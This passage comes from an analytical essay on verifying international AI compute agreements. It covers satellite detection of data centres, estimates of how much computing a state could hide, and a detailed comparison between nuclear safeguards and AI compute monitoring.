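The other case is Colossus, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis. Local permits in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The pictures had a practical effect because residents could compare them with a permit. An undeclared site has no such permit, and a rival state may not allow flights over its territory.

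Epoch AI also used images of Colossus's cooling equipment to estimate that the site could draw between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300. At about one kilowatt per H100, that range corresponds to 200,000 to 500,000 chips. Satellite images can therefore confirm that a site is very large, but not that an operator has moved a few thousand chips elsewhere.

Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, while a state hiding a data centre would want to understate what it was building. Images can expose either false claim if analysts know where to look. They are most informative during construction, when foundations, steelwork and cooling equipment appear in sequence and the unfinished interior may show where the racks will go. Once the roof is on and the site is running, little besides the parked cars changes outside.

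Thermal images may help find data centres that are operating, because nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful signs of activity at data centres but leaves this for future research. Heat could suggest that a building was in use, but it would not show whether the computers inside were training a model.

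### Why smaller sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites work well for finding data centres above 10 megawatts. They base this on one test, in which Joshua Clymer's software examined images for signs of data centres. The software detected every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and software that finds half of such sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

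The result above 10 megawatts may also be too encouraging because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even sites of 50 to 100 megawatts or more may look too generic for analysts to find unless they already know where the sites are.

Large sites are easier to spot than small ones in large part because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but a large array of cooling towers would look out of place on a building that size. A site with 1,000 H100s could use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. The table shows these signs alongside the time a site of each size would need to match the computing used to train GPT-4, if its H100s ran at 40 per cent of peak speed.

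| H100s | Approximate power | Outside appearance | Time to match GPT-4's training computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and electrical equipment | 6 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 2 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Similar to many commercial buildings | 20 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive cooling equipment | 17 years |

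Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on what an agreement bans. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed that in about a month. Other proposals set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which even 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach. As developers find more efficient training methods, a fixed limit will allow more capable models, and lowering it will make violations harder to find.

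Electricity records become less useful for finding smaller sites too. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, but so do smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so a search for small sites would produce far more false alarms. Investigators also need the electricity company's help, which a rival state is unlikely to allow.

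People and paperwork can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. WireScreen found a contract, worth about $55 million, that a Chinese military university had awarded to a commercial supplier for a 474-node computing cluster. If each node held eight accelerators, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips and draw around 4 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. But secret purchases would be missing from such records, as they would from the PLA's published requests.

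Smaller sites also employ fewer people who could report them, which helps keep them secret, much as compartmentalisation did for Biopreparat. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, but two contain no measures for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding these sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls.

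### An estimate of what China could hide

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China place their chips in monitored data centres and slow the development of AI. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement estimates how many chips a government could keep outside the deal.

China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research. This is an 80 per cent interval, so the group gives a one-in-five chance that the true share lies outside it. The reader puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate relies on the supplement's assumptions that China competently diverts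 chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the Plan A scenario, describes how investigators would find undeclared data centres. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the Plan A group expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. This depends on the industry being very concentrated. A summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox puts the share of AI computing in large, declarable data centres at about 99 per cent.

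These figures are estimates from models that rely on judgement, because no government has ever tried to find every AI chip in a rival country. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

The smuggling record gives some reason to think that an upper limit of 1.4 per cent is too low. On Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had brought about twice that share of the world's AI computing into China by the end of 2025, and public allegations covered less than half of it. But the smugglers had more than a year and faced weaker enforcement than the plan assumes. The AI Futures Project's estimate is therefore best read as what might be possible under policies governments have not yet adopted.

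After acquiring the chips, China would have to run them without attracting attention. A comment on the follow-up post notes that the figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents does not account for detection. Epoch AI's figures from January 2026 imply that this many would need about a gigawatt for the chips alone. Newer chips will need less power, but the project would still require either large sites, which satellites might find, or a great many small ones, each with its own staff and power supply.

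A government might also find evidence without being sure what it meant. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that radar can give clear warning of a missile attack, but governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether AI development had become dangerous, and those experts often disagree. Missing chips and an unusually warm building could cause similar disputes, especially if acting on that evidence meant ending the deal.

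### How much slower a secret project would be

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow progress about sixfold (80 per cent interval: 3.5 to 8) during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A project with a tenth of an open project's computing would take about six years to make the progress the open project made in one. This estimate is also a modelled judgement, and most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how quickly AI software is improving now.

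In one version of the scenario, the gap is much larger than tenfold. The secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. The ratio is therefore about 200 to one. If every tenfold cut had the same effect,

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ 200) ≈ 62

and the 80 per cent interval would stretch from about 18 to 120. This calculation extends the estimate well beyond the tenfold cut it describes, so it shows mainly how uncertain the delay becomes. Alexander reports the group's conclusion that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

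A secret project could progress faster by copying methods that others publish. The plan tries to limit this by slowing the development of new algorithms while letting the declared projects use more computing, which a secret project cannot copy. A commenter on *AI 2040* objects that researchers could still discover and publish an algorithm that made very powerful AI possible on modest hardware. A small hidden cluster could then be dangerous even if it had far less computing power than the declared projects.

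Another commenter would prefer to restrict the supply of chips and accept some progress in algorithms. If a state hid 1 per cent of the world's AI computing, it would have 2 million H100-equivalents from a stock of 200 million, but only 200,000 from a stock of 20 million. With the smaller stock, the secret project would be just as far behind in relative terms, but it would have much less computing for military work.

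The absolute amount of computing power matters because an army may not need to keep up with the leading AI companies. Over 90 days, 500,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If the chips could work together efficiently, they could train a model that would be very useful for cyber operations or intelligence, though far behind the best models of 2029.

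## Where the comparison between weapons plants and AI computing fails

Many plans for monitoring AI data centres borrow from nuclear inspections. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The hopeful reading of that record is an argument in three steps:

1. Inspectors and spies found hidden programmes in civilian facilities often enough to deter states from starting them.
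2. AI computing resembles those facilities in the ways that made the programmes detectable.
3. Similar verification would therefore work for AI.

The evidence for deterrence is mixed. Baker found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards in the roughly fifty years since those safeguards began, though Iraq's crash plan of 1990 came close to being one. But seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the most advanced programmes relied on secret plants. Safeguards may have deterred states from cheating at declared sites more than from seeking weapons, and nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden.

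Even a perfect nuclear record would be a poor guide to AI unless computing resembled a weapons plant. Advocates of the comparison disagree about which part of a nuclear programme a chip resembles. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, because computing power strongly affects what an AI system can do, much as the amount of nuclear material affects a bomb's yield. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares training a model with enriching uranium, and notes that a chip is then more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

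In the diversion of 5 per cent of a cluster, every chip stayed in place, which makes the chips more like centrifuges than uranium. Inspectors can count uranium and follow it, but with a centrifuge they also have to find out what it is making, because it can make reactor fuel or bomb material without moving.

### A stock and a flow

Nuclear material is a stock, so inspectors can weigh it. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so at an honest plant

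uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

1,000 kilograms of natural uranium contain about 7.11 kilograms of uranium-235. A plant could turn them into 97 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent, with 4.85 kilograms of uranium-235 in the fuel and 2.26 in the waste. If someone took 10 kilograms of the fuel, the accounts would be short by half a kilogram of uranium-235, and they would still be short a year later. The material would be missing even at a very large plant, where measurement errors can hide a loss of this size.

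Computing and enrichment both use machine time, which can't be recovered once it has passed. Centrifuge hours yield a product that inspectors can weigh, but training an AI model leaves them no balance of material to check, because training doesn't use up the data. A chip that trained a model for an army also looks no different afterwards.

This difference limits what a surprise visit can achieve. Suppose inspectors visit a data centre on twelve random days in a year, and a secret job runs for 90 days. The chance that at least one visit falls during the job is

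1 − (1 − 90/365)^12 ≈ 97%

An operator secretly running a military AI job in a civilian data centre could stop it within minutes, so inspectors who gave an hour's notice might find nothing. Someone who had stolen plutonium from a civilian plant would have to put it back before the inspectors arrived to hide the theft.

Enrichment also scatters particles that inspectors can find years later, and Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart. The trained model is a kind of trace, but someone can carry it away on a disk. Inspectors therefore need a record made while the chips are running, such as power measurements or hashed network traffic. If the recording equipment fails for a month, they cannot recover that month's measurements later.

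### Copies, owners and thresholds

The biggest difference between models and nuclear material is that people can copy models. A stolen bomb design is of little use without the material, but as Sastry and colleagues point out, someone with moderate expertise who obtains a trained model can skip the expensive training. A theft also leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it. After South Africa dismantled its bombs, inspectors could check its stock of uranium, but a government that gave up a military model could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Running a copy still takes chips, which limits how widely an army can use it, though a few hundred chips are enough for many tasks.

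AI also has far more users than nuclear technology, which helps put it in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. But an agreement limited to data centres above 10 megawatts might not need many more inspections than nuclear safeguards do. A 2023 estimate put the number of such data centres at between 335 and 1,325, though companies have built more since. The IAEA carried out checks at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations in 2024. The harder problem is that a single site can serve thousands of customers with different secrets.

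Private companies own most AI computing sites. Several works in Hatz's review consider this a difference from early nuclear technology, which governments controlled, but Baker considers it a similarity because safeguards already apply to many private nuclear companies. Private ownership does make it harder to assign blame for a forbidden training run, since a customer, a cloud company or a government could be behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report could indicate complicity. But a company may not know what its customer is doing, as Microsoft said was the case with Unit 8200.

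AI also has no agreed counterpart to the significant quantity, which is based on how much material a bomb needs. According to Baker, critics of the official nuclear figures think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much material. Proposed limits on AI training differ far more, by a factor of 1,000. Governments have not agreed which capability such a limit should prevent. If better methods halved the computing needed for that capability every year, a limit that was right at the start would be 32 times too high after five years.

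Training may also become a worse measure of what a model can do. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain new capabilities from extra computing while they run, without further training. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to hold back a particular capability forever. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

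### Where the likeness holds

AI chips come from even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. Sastry and colleagues report that each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Governments could require that company to record its customers or refuse some sales. This advantage may not last, because export controls give other countries a reason to build their own supply chains. Border guards can detect some nuclear material by its radiation but cannot detect chips this way, and smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips.

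Large AI sites are also easy to spot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a photograph of a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus beside a nuclear power station, and describes both as possible to detect and monitor.

A large training cluster uses far more power than a small centrifuge plant. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern centrifuge plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. If the plant took a year, its average power use would be

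5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 29 kilowatts

A cluster that could do as much computing in two months as GPT-4's training required would need about 10 megawatts, roughly 350 times the power that about 30 H100s use. Such high power demand can help inspectors find the cluster. They lose this advantage when an army only adapts an existing model, since a single server may be enough.

Weapons plants and AI computing both need specialised staff, who may reveal what they know. Interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence work suit AI computing as well as weapons plants because they do not depend on what a site produces. A defector exposed Biopreparat, and a similar insider could expose a secret training run. But Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would reliably detect small deployments of AI, which need few people.

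### Baker's comparison and later revisions

Baker's 2023 study appears to be the first close comparison of verification for nuclear and AI agreements. Baker identified the objections states had raised in nuclear negotiations and asked whether each would be harder to overcome for AI.

Experience with nuclear weapons and safeguards helps answer states that might object to data centre inspections because they would reveal locations, endanger technical secrets or lack a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and expanded over decades. Baker's rough calculations suggested that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

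Baker's "qualified optimism" depended on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on states setting up a limited system that they could strengthen later. Much of the difficulty lies in these two preparations. There is a precedent for covering a warhead, but it does not show that engineers can build an equivalent for a computer program.

The 2023 study considered only large training runs and relied mainly on features built into chips. In 2025 Baker and colleagues kept the nuclear distinction between declared and undeclared activity and adapted a framework that the IAEA uses. But because they doubted the security of current chips, they added external sensors, network monitoring and methods based on people. They also extended the analysis from training models to running them at scale.

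Daley makes a different objection, that solving one problem can worsen another. If inspectors use better AI to analyse a data centre's records, they may detect more violations but also infer more about the company's research and the state's military capacity. The state may then hand over less data, leaving the inspectors less certain than before. Baker's method of comparing one difficulty at a time would miss this effect. Daley's argument is plausible, but nobody has tested how strong the effect would be in a working system.

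### Different features have different precedents

No single past technology matches AI computing in every respect.

| Feature of AI computing | Closest past technology | Experience with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count the chips | Missiles | Inspectors counted them under several treaties |
| Satellites can see large sites | Missile silos | Satellites were enough to verify the first limits |
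| The same machine can do permitted or forbidden work | Centrifuges | Inspectors check declared plants but have missed secret ones |
| Companies fear for their trade secrets | Chemical plants | Companies accept inspections with managed access |
| One small copy can produce many more | Bacteria | No inspectorate exists |
| Military and civilian versions may differ only in software | Cyber weapons | States have agreed only non-binding norms |

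People who compare AI with missiles are more optimistic about verification than those who compare it with bacteria, and AI does resemble both in some ways. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology because they are big industrial sites that can serve both companies and armies.

AI hardware mostly resembles technologies that states have inspected with some success, while trained models resemble technologies that states have never managed to inspect. History therefore gives some support to the idea that inspectors could account for the chips at large declared sites, but much less to the idea that they could control what happens to the models.

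### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the suspicious sites. According to Daley, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

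Suppose, for illustration, that seismologists recorded 100 ambiguous events in a year. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test, their chances of catching a violation would be as follows:

| Secret tests among the 100 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% |

Seven inspections are better than three, and inspectors who chose the most suspicious events would do better still. But seismologists could not determine whether a 53 per cent chance was enough, because that depended on how much a rival would gain from ten secret tests and how much it feared exposure.

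The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how much it mattered depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, notes that opponents emphasised the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be.

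Later treaties also suggest that better monitoring does not determine whether governments will accept a treaty. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that had no verification measures of its own. American intelligence agencies doubted they could confidently verify it once an older treaty's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply because nuclear weapons were expensive to maintain. By contrast, the monitoring network for the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's known tests, as Baker reports, yet that treaty has not entered into force.

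Governments negotiating over AI would have to decide what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. Daley expects some demands for stricter checks would address real weaknesses, while others would be attempts to block the agreement.

Governments must also want an agreement. Some Cold War agreements depended partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A state that expects a permanent advantage from winning an AI race has less reason to accept limits, and better inspections would not change that.

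### Whether the comparison is still useful

Some critics conclude that AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to help. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not closely alike. It can provide concepts for describing rivalry between states, show which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

It is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI, and this requires attention to how the two fields differ. The case for ambitious proposals is weaker, because a precedent for discussing a policy is not evidence that the policy would work. Hatz's sample is also skewed towards the comparison, since it includes only works that already use the nuclear record to draw lessons for AI.

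The comparison is most useful for suggesting questions about an AI agreement, such as what inspectors can count, what traces a violation leaves, and who looks for undeclared sites. The negotiators of the IAEA's comprehensive agreements gave the agency little power to search for secret plants. According to explanations Baker collected, which have little documentary support, the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find such plants and that most countries could not build everything they needed without outside help.

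Iraq showed that these assumptions were unsafe, but each country had to agree separately to the stronger inspections that followed, and dozens have not. An AI agreement that covered only today's largest clusters could have the same weakness if inspectors needed a new treaty each time smaller clusters became dangerous.
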